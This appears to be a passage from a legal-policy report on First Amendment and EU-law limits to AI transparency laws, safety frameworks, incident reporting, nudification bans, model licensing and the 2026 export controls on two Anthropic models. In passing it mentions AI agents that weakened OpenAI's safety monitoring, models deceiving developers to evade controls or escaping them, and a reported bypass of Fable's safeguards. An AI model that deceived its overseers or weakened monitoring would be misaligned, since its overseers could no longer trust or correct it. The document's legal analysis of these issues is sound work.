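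xAI also warns that Koh's reasoning has no limit. Consumers would like to know why a Rolex costs so much, how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If any information about a product counts as commercial speech, and informing buyers is always a good enough reason, states could demand all of it.

This is a serious objection to the Oregon ruling. But Central Hudson still requires the state to show a substantial interest, and Bernal noted that consumer curiosity alone is usually not enough. xAI's own rule is also very broad. A food company that would prefer not to list its ingredients has said nothing misleading either, so a judge who accepted the rule would need a separate exception to uphold ingredient labeling requirements.

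California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, supports the state. It wants a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, and argues that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI unduly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. Legal Advocates and California want something close to rational basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. They worry that even intermediate scrutiny would let companies delay new laws in court.

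The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, should help California, because a developer's training data, like a factory's emissions, is a fact about its own operations. xAI could argue that its datasets are more like suppliers' emissions, since other people created much of the content. But the judges objected to the supply-chain reports partly because companies would have to collect or estimate other firms' data, and xAI already has its datasets.

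The judges could therefore uphold Bernal's decision under Central Hudson and again leave the Zauderer question undecided. If they instead adopted xAI's proposed rule for companies that have said nothing, they would endanger SB 53 as well as AB 2013.

### Trade secrets

xAI's second claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Whether publication amounts to a taking depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality. In that case, a pesticide maker had a strong claim for data it had submitted while a statute promised to keep them secret, but not for data it submitted after Congress had changed the rules.

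This gives xAI a reasonable argument about models it released before California adopted AB 2013 in 2024, because it could not have known it would have to describe their training data. The argument is weaker for later models. xAI can also cite Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public.

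The claim failed before Bernal because xAI had not identified its secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms and did not say, for instance, that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The quite general summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic make the claim even harder to support. If California accepts them, xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more.

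The drug companies also lost their takings claim in Oregon, partly because a company in a heavily regulated industry has less reason to expect secrecy. That reasoning applies less well to AI developers, because they faced few specific rules when they built their earlier models.

SB 53 avoids most of this problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Oregon's experience shows the drawback of such a rule. By May 2020, drug companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and the state had published none of the claimed secrets as of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in 2025. An AI developer could likewise remove so much that readers learn very little from its published framework. To limit this, SB 53 requires developers to describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

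### The duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

The three state laws for frontier models combine several duties, and a court would probably judge each one separately.

| Duty | Fact or opinion? | Who receives it | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Mostly fact | The public | Central Hudson |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Both | The public | Central Hudson for test results, possibly strict scrutiny for predictions |
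| Report safety incidents | Mostly fact | The state | Rational basis or Central Hudson |
| Undergo an independent audit (Illinois) | The auditor gives the opinion | The auditor | Rational basis, but stricter for any duty to publish the findings |

#### Safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use, and how they protect model weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

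A developer's best argument comes from X Corp. A developer that thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated must still write a plan in the state's terms, with thresholds for deciding when a model becomes dangerous. That arguably makes it endorse the state's view that the danger is worth planning for. The developer could add that frameworks are not commercial speech, because SB 53 is meant to protect potential victims of an attack, who may never buy the product.

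The state would answer that the company writes its own thresholds and can say in the same document that it considers the risk remote. "We test every model for its ability to help make a virus" is either true or false. Business customers and investors have reason to care whether it is true, since an accident could lead to lawsuits or force the developer to withdraw the model. The judges in X Corp. also accepted that a state might require companies to disclose their existing policies. The state's position seems stronger, although a developer with no policy on a topic would have to create one.

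Under Central Hudson, California would still have to show that publication makes people safer. It has no equivalent of the emissions studies, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. It could argue that companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can read and that the state can fine them for breaking.

#### Summaries of risk assessments

When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Some of this is factual, such as a report that the model solved 43 of 100 hacking tasks in a test run by an outside laboratory. But an assessment usually ends with a judgment, such as that the model would give an inexperienced attacker little extra help.

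The developer would compare that judgment to the climate-risk reports. Both involve predictions about uncertain events on a subject that divides experts and politicians, and in both cases the state chooses the questions. If the court agreed and applied strict scrutiny, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass death, but it would struggle to explain why a confidential report, voluntary publication or a direct safety requirement would not work.

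The state's best reply is that SB 53 requires only a summary of an assessment the company has already made under its own framework, without dictating its conclusions. The assessment also concerns what the company's own product can do, while a climate-risk report concerns how the outside world might affect the company. The assessment is therefore more like a manufacturer's report on the safety of its machine, which courts have long accepted. Even so, this duty is the one most likely to fail. A court could uphold the part about tests and evaluators and block only the part that calls for predictions.

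Developers give the summaries of risks from internal use only to the state, but NetChoice shows that confidentiality alone does not prevent strict scrutiny. Koh's approach would help the state more, because predicting whether a model could escape its controls is a technical judgment, not necessarily a political one.

#### Incident reports

The state has its strongest case on incident reports. A developer must tell the state when an incident occurred, why it qualifies under the law, and briefly what happened. In the Oregon case, Koh quoted a judge who listed accident and spill reports among the thousands of routine duties that need no extensive First Amendment analysis.

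A developer could object that it takes interpretation to decide whether some incidents must be reported. SB 53 covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might reasonably say that the agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring had only misunderstood their instructions. This objection might defeat a fine for failing to report a doubtful case, but it would be a poor reason to strike down the whole reporting duty.

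#### Audits

Giving the auditors in Illinois access to records and staff is mainly conduct, not speech, and the audit report expresses the auditors' opinion. A developer would have a stronger free-speech claim if it had to publish a conclusion it disagreed with, such as that its safeguards were inadequate.

A developer challenging such a law could cite Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich (2006), in which the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The judges thought the sticker conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message. The state could reply that an audit of whether a company followed its own framework leaves much less room for subjective judgment, because the company wrote the standard.

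New York's duties resemble California's, but its judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reads Zauderer more broadly. In National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell (2001), it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury, although the law's main purpose was to reduce pollution rather than correct misleading advertisements. New York might therefore get the lenient standard for the factual parts of its safety frameworks, even if California has to meet Central Hudson.

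### Drafting a law that is more likely to survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. They also suggest tying each disclosure to an AI product or service, or to how the company develops and uses it, especially where the information helps people evaluate a model. They advise against making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue or make judgments based on that view.

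Suppose a bill requires every developer to "explain how its models threaten humanity". The developer would have to give an opinion and accept that the threat exists. A legally safer version would require it to list the tests done on its models for hacking ability and for help with biological weapons, the scores, who ran the tests, and the safeguards applied before release. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary could truthfully report all of this without conceding that the danger is real.

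The drawback of the safer version is that scores can mislead without an explanation. The danger from a model that solves 43 percent of hacking tasks, for example, depends partly on how hard the tasks are. The state could require a description of the tasks, which is still factual, and let outside experts draw the conclusion. It could also ask for the company's conclusion in a separate, confidential section that a court could strike out without affecting the rest.

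Legislators should also record why they want each disclosure. California lost its argument about misleading environmental claims for lack of evidence, and xAI used a supporter's remark about bias to attack the purpose of AB 2013. A bill's sponsors could explain which decisions each disclosure would help a customer, investor or researcher make, and cite any evidence that similar reports have changed companies' behaviour. Congress would need the same care with a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency requirements for training data, because the First Amendment applies equally to federal laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that if a badly designed statute is struck down, the precedent can make better laws harder to defend.

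## Is building or releasing an AI model protected expression?

US courts have not settled this question, and the answer may differ for a model's code, its outputs and the way it runs. If a court treats a safety rule as restricting speech based on its content, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny. If it treats the model as a tool, the rule will usually survive. xAI has raised the issue in two lawsuits, over laws in Colorado and Minnesota. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its law and then replaced it, and an appeals court has suspended Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools without giving reasons. No court has ruled on the merits in either case.

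### Is a model like source code?

The argument that software is speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California who wrote an encryption program. US export rules required Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code online. In Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the code was expression, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. The panel stressed that its holding did not cover all software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

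The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that a model's weights differ from source code. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file of numbers. People distribute such a file so that computers can run it, and hardly anyone reads it to learn an idea. Some researchers do study weights to find out how a model represents concepts, and their exchanges are more like those of the cryptographers in *Bernstein*. Rozenshtein denies only a general right, so his argument leaves room for courts to protect particular uses, or to strike down a law that bans a model for the opinions in its output.

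### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defend broad protection for a model's answers in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They base it on the rights of the company, which shapes what the model says, and of users, who have a right to receive information and to use a model to compose their own speech. They do not think the chatbot itself has rights.

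Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's outputs are no one's protected speech. In his view, a company does not know what its model will produce for a particular user, so the output does not communicate the company's message. The user does not write the output either, and the model has no rights. Salib accepts that outputs help people speak and learn, but he argues that limits on them should be reviewed under the less strict rules for activities that make speech easier.

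Salib's argument is strongest for an answer that surprises the developer, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, and weaker when a company deliberately trains a model to take a particular position on a contested subject. Users' rights are also harder to dismiss than the company's. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights.

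In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called for test cases to establish that models are speech. The choice of case could matter a great deal, because judges may be more willing to protect a chatbot that discusses politics than an image generator that makes fake nudes of schoolchildren.

### What courts have said so far

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content rules to a feed, even if it uses algorithms to do so. It did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being still makes an expressive choice if a company leaves it to a language model to decide which posts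 are hateful. A developer that trains its model to follow written principles can use the majority's reasoning, but the Court has not decided how far that reasoning extends.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view.

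### Colorado: a lawsuit without a ruling

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". They also had to carry out impact assessments and make disclosures to the state, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

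xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records six claims under four parts of the Constitution:

- the First Amendment
- the Commerce Clause
- the Due Process Clause, which courts use against laws too vague to follow, among other things
- the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts unequal treatment by the state.

xAI argued on free speech grounds that Colorado's AI bias law would make developers stop pursuing objective truth and instead promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) quotes the phrase "state-enforced orthodoxy".

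Colorado would have had a good answer in Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), where the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. A score that determines who gets an interview is closer to a hiring decision than to an opinion about race. xAI's argument would have been much stronger if Colorado had used the law to control what Grok tells people who ask about racial justice.

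The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, in the Trump administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law. It based its intervention on equal protection, objecting that the law made companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination that favoured diversity (Justice Department, 2026). McDermott reports that the department also objected to compelled speech, but that objection does not appear in its announcement.

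By then lawmakers were expected to rewrite the law, so the parties asked the court to put the case on hold. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order bars the state from starting enforcement or investigations over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Chung did not assess any of xAI's claims, although some headlines said that the court had blocked the law. He approved an unopposed pause that would save everyone the cost of litigation.

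On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the old law with a narrower one. It drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool is used in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer data correction and human review. Developers must still give their business customers technical documentation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

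xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request the injunction. The rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to them on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. If xAI continues, it will have to find a new focus, because the duty that best supported its "orthodoxy" argument is gone and most of what remains is disclosure.

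### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 raises the question of whether a state can make a developer pay for whatever its model produces, which also matters for frontier models. The law forbids companies to let users "nudify" an identifiable person, meaning to create a realistic image of an intimate part that the original picture did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. Lawmakers heard from three women who said a man they trusted had altered photographs of them and dozens of others. They also received a study estimating that one tool made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) identifies the tool as Grok.

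xAI does not dispute that the state may fight such images, but it says the law covers far too much, including pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear. The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies that the harm lies in showing what a person chose to cover. A photograph of a swimmer in a Speedo is therefore lawful, but an AI image that puts a fully dressed man in one is not. The law has no exception for consent, so it could even apply to adults who alter pictures of themselves. The state answers that they can take a nude photograph instead.

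The state has a harder time defending the ban when it comes to satire. It says that the ban exempts parody because a reasonable person would not believe the image, and that people can still use Photoshop because the law exempts work requiring substantial human skill. But a caption can make a realistic picture satirical, and most people can't use Photoshop well. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

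The other main objection is that liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it had good safeguards and neither knew about an image nor intended anyone to make it. xAI calculates that 100,000 images could bring $50 billion in penalties, TechSpot reports. Under Texas's milder rule, described by Fortune (2026), the owner of a website or app is liable if it knew that the person shown had not consented, or if it failed to remove the image promptly. Minnesota compares such remedies to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. More than half of victims do not know who made the image. xAI made over 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026.

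This is a good reply to the Texas law but not to the EU's new ban. The ban also applies before anyone makes an image, but it exempts careful providers and consensual images. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota would have to explain why a rule like the EU's would protect victims less well. The state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images in State v. Casillas (2020), and Techdirt argues that lawmakers ignored the court's guidance on drafting such laws narrowly.

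Minnesota argues that strict scrutiny does not apply because its law regulates a tool. It cites a copyright case in which judges said that selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores is not the same as reading the books. It also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because xAI's own terms forbid them to make these images. Conway's ruling in Garcia suggests that xAI can assert those rights, at least for users who want lawful images.

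Even if some uses of the tool are protected, xAI may lose because it made a facial challenge, an attack on the whole law. Under Moody, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If 950 of every 1,000 images covered by the ban were unprotected and 50 were protected satire, the facial challenge would probably fail. Someone who wanted to make one of the satirical images could still challenge the law as applied to that image.

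### The delay and the appeal

Governor Tim Walz signed Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because he thought a company that feared serious harm would have acted sooner. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had also already disabled nudification for Minnesota users. The company reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing prompts from the state, though that figure does not show how many were lawful.

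Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, 2026, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*). The Justice Department had filed a statement criticising the law but took no position on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended the ban during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. Judges normally consider the chance of success before granting such a request, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. It does not reveal whether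 they were troubled by the law's breadth, by strict liability or only by Frank's view of the delay. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, wrote in November that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable.

### What this means for frontier models

The same developer could face very different odds depending on what a safety rule controls.

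| Rule | If models and outputs are speech | If the model is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the model from helping with weapons | Probably strict scrutiny, because the rule depends on what the answer says | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if it burdens users' speech |
| Keep the model able to be shut down | At most intermediate scrutiny | Rational basis |
| Do not release a model above a set risk level | Intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending on how the law defines risk | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if it burdens users' speech |

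#### Help with weapons

A state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing a biological attack. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, even though the ban restricted speech. But that law applied only to people who knew what kind of group they were helping, and a developer rarely knows who is asking its model a question.

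Strict liability would therefore be risky here too. Suppose people ask a model for help with a weapon 10,000 times a year and its safeguards stop 99.9 percent of these requests. At Minnesota's maximum rate, the ten failures would cost the developer $5 million. The developer could reduce that bill by refusing more questions about viruses, including those from students and doctors. A duty to test the model and take reasonable precautions would put less pressure on lawful speech and be easier for a state to defend. The duty should also cover only help that goes beyond what a library offers. Otherwise, the state will struggle to show that restricting the model makes anyone safer.

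#### The ability to shut down

A shutdown duty applies whatever the model outputs. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore where prostitution took place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Even if Volokh and his co-authors are right, a developer would have a weak case against a duty to build an off switch.

The duty becomes more contentious if it covers copies outside the developer's control. Nobody can switch off weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the duty would in effect ban open release. A law that covered only the copies a developer runs or controls would avoid this problem.

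#### A ban on release

A ban on release blocks all of a model's output, including harmless answers, so it burdens users' speech more than a filter does. But a large burden does not by itself trigger strict scrutiny. For example, the law that could have closed TikTok faced only intermediate scrutiny.

How a law defines risk could decide which level of scrutiny applies. If a state bans the release of models that can break into computer networks without human help, it is regulating what the models do, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would help prove the danger. If it bans models that are too good at changing voters' minds, the danger lies in the persuasive force of speech, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. A ban based on weapons knowledge falls between these cases, because the harm requires a person to read the answer and act on it. A law that also required developers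 to get an official's permission before release would separately face the objection Bernstein made to the export licence.

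## When is registration or permission before release more than a court will accept?

Courts will usually accept a duty to register, because it only gives the authorities information about who is building powerful models. A licence requirement is much harder to defend because it lets the authorities stop a release. Under EU law, a country must show that checks after release would come too late, and US courts require clear standards and quick review if the licence restricts speech. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that it could exercise something close to a licensing power. It has published no criteria for using that power, yet export-control law gives challengers few grounds to object.

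### From a name on a list to a licence

| Measure | Example | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Register the developer | New York's RAISE Act | It knows who the large developers are |
| Notify a model | EU AI Act, for models above 10^25 FLOP | It knows about a particular model and can classify it |
| Enter a system in a public database | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | It can check entries, and so can the public |
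| Wait for a government test | US access framework of 2026, up to 30 days | It can examine a model before others get it |
| Obtain a licence | US export controls on two Anthropic models | It can refuse access to a model or end it |

The Paypers reported that New York had opened its register by November 2026. Registration identifies the developer but does not involve approval of its models. A challenger would struggle to suggest a milder rule, since a state cannot enforce safety duties without knowing who they apply to. The AI Act's notification rule requires developers to disclose more, sometimes before training ends, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply.

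Providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III must register themselves and their systems in the AI Act's database before selling the systems. They fill in the entries themselves, and no official has to approve them. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop registration for systems that providers consider exempt under Article 6(3), but lawmakers kept a lighter version of the requirement in the Digital Omnibus. This requirement is easy to defend, because without an entry the authorities might never learn that a provider had exempted its system.

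### When EU law allows a permit

In Canal Satélite Digital (2002), Spain required companies selling decoders for digital television to register and have their devices certified first, even if the decoders were already lawfully on sale elsewhere in the EU. The Court of Justice treated this as a restriction on trade and set out when a country may require such a permit:

- The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and companies must know them in advance.
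- The procedure must not essentially repeat checks that another authority has already made.
- Checks after the product goes on sale must come too late to be effective.
- The procedure must not be so slow or expensive that it deters companies from going ahead.

Suppose Spain required a licence for every frontier model. Whether checks after release would be enough depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Spain could answer that some harm happens at once, because someone who gets a working recipe for a pathogen on the first day still has it after the model is withdrawn. Spain would need evidence that the model can produce such a recipe. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a licence is much easier to justify.

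The ban on repeating checks would also stop Spain from demanding a test of the model's hacking ability if the EU's AI Office had already done one, unless Spain explained what the first test had missed.

A court would probably reject a Spanish licensing requirement without reaching these questions. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. The AI Act's preamble adds that they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it.

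Even a simple national register can be unlawful. Italy required online platforms and search engines to join a register, report on their economic situation and pay a contribution. Airbnb, Google, Amazon and others challenged these rules, and in May 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against Italy (C-662/22 and the cases decided with it). Under the E-Commerce Directive, the country where an online provider is established is mainly responsible for regulating its services. Another country may restrict a particular service for reasons such as public security or health, but it may not impose general duties on a whole category of providers. A French register of AI developers would be unlawful for the same reason if it covered a chatbot company based in Ireland, even if registering took little effort. France could still register companies based in France.

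These limits bind member states, so they would not prevent the EU from creating its own model register or licence. Judges would probably review an EU licence leniently. But as with the returning lorries, lawmakers would need evidence about the licence itself, such as how long an office takes to assess a model and what the delay costs.

### What a public register may reveal

In WM and Sovim (2022), the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that let any member of the public look up who ultimately owned a company. Lawmakers wanted the rule to deter money laundering. The register gave the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share of the business. The court found that public access seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, since anyone could copy the information and build a profile of the owner's wealth.

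An earlier version of the law limited access to people with a legitimate interest, which the Commission said was hard to define. The Court held that this difficulty did not justify opening the register to everyone. It accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest.

A public list of models, their developers and their training compute reveals very little about any individual, so the ruling would hardly affect it. The AI Act's database does include the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system, but these reveal much less than information about a person's wealth. Lawmakers would find it hard to justify publishing the home addresses of safety researchers or a list of everyone with access to a model's weights, though they could make such details available to the regulator alone.

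### US courts and prior restraint

US courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it, is unconstitutional. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the licensing scheme lacked safeguards. Under the ruling, a censor must promptly approve a film or go to court to stop it, and must prove in court that the film is not protected speech. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule quickly.

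In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), an Ohio city had left the criteria for permits to its mayor, who could decide which newspapers put vending racks on the pavement and set any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. The Court let a newspaper challenge the scheme without applying for a permit, because a publisher that depends on an official's goodwill may censor itself. It contrasted the scheme with building permits, which officials can rarely use to control what people say.

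If courts treat AI models as tools, a licence to release one is like a building permit and does not need the Freedman safeguards. If they treat release as speech, the safeguards required depend largely on what the licensing office examines. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court held that a permit for large events in a park did not need all of the Freedman safeguards, because the city did not consider what people would say there. Clear standards and access to a court were enough. A licensing office could rely on that decision if it tests whether a model can break into networks by itself, but it would need the full safeguards if it reads the model's answers about politics.

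Registration can also fail if it covers too much ordinary speech. In Watchtower v. Stratton (2002), the Court struck down a village's permit requirement for door-to-door callers, even though the permit was free and officials routinely granted it. A state would face that precedent if it made every hobbyist register before posting a small model online. New York's register, by contrast, covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

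EU and US law may therefore treat open weights in opposite ways. In EU law, the best reason to require a permit is that nobody can recall the weights after release. In the US, a permit requirement for open weights invites the free-speech objection, because publishing a file looks more like speech than running a paid service does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building the First Amendment's protections into any licensing scheme. This seems sensible, because protections such as clear criteria and deadlines would burden the government little and could keep a court from striking the scheme down.

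### The directive of 12 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified benchmark.

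The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. But it doesn't prevent officials from using powers they find in other laws, and they did so ten days later.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

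*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

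On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

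Under a full proportionality test, the first letter would probably have failed on necessity. The exemptions of 26 June show that a narrower order was possible, and if Anthropic was right about the other models, an order that left them available did little for security. The government could reply that it had to act quickly and narrowed the order within two weeks. That might excuse an overly broad order for a few days, but it does not explain why Anthropic's own engineers, who might have repaired the flaw, also lost access.

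### Why courts have so little to review

The department's legal authority was doubtful. Its letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence in countries including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or source code. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to such access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Commerce's best reply is that rivals can use the answers to train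 their own models, a practice called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

These arguments might well succeed under ordinary administrative law. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The department therefore did not have to seek public comment, and a challenger cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the decision was arbitrary or ignored an obvious alternative, as the car-safety agency did in State Farm. Congress wanted officials to be able to stop a sensitive shipment quickly, without a public debate about what makes it sensitive.

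A challenger can still claim that the department exceeded its powers, but must show much more than a doubtful reading of the statute. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court said that such claims rarely succeed, because the agency must have acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. A challenger is unlikely to meet that test if the statute does not clearly say whether remote access is an export.

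Constitutional claims are also available. In August Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Anthropic could have made a similar claim about the export letter, particularly as the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. That claim would have been harder to prove, because an outside company had reported a specific flaw.

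The known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to annul the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argues, among other things, that the department exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled on that argument.

### Is the voluntary framework a licence in practice?

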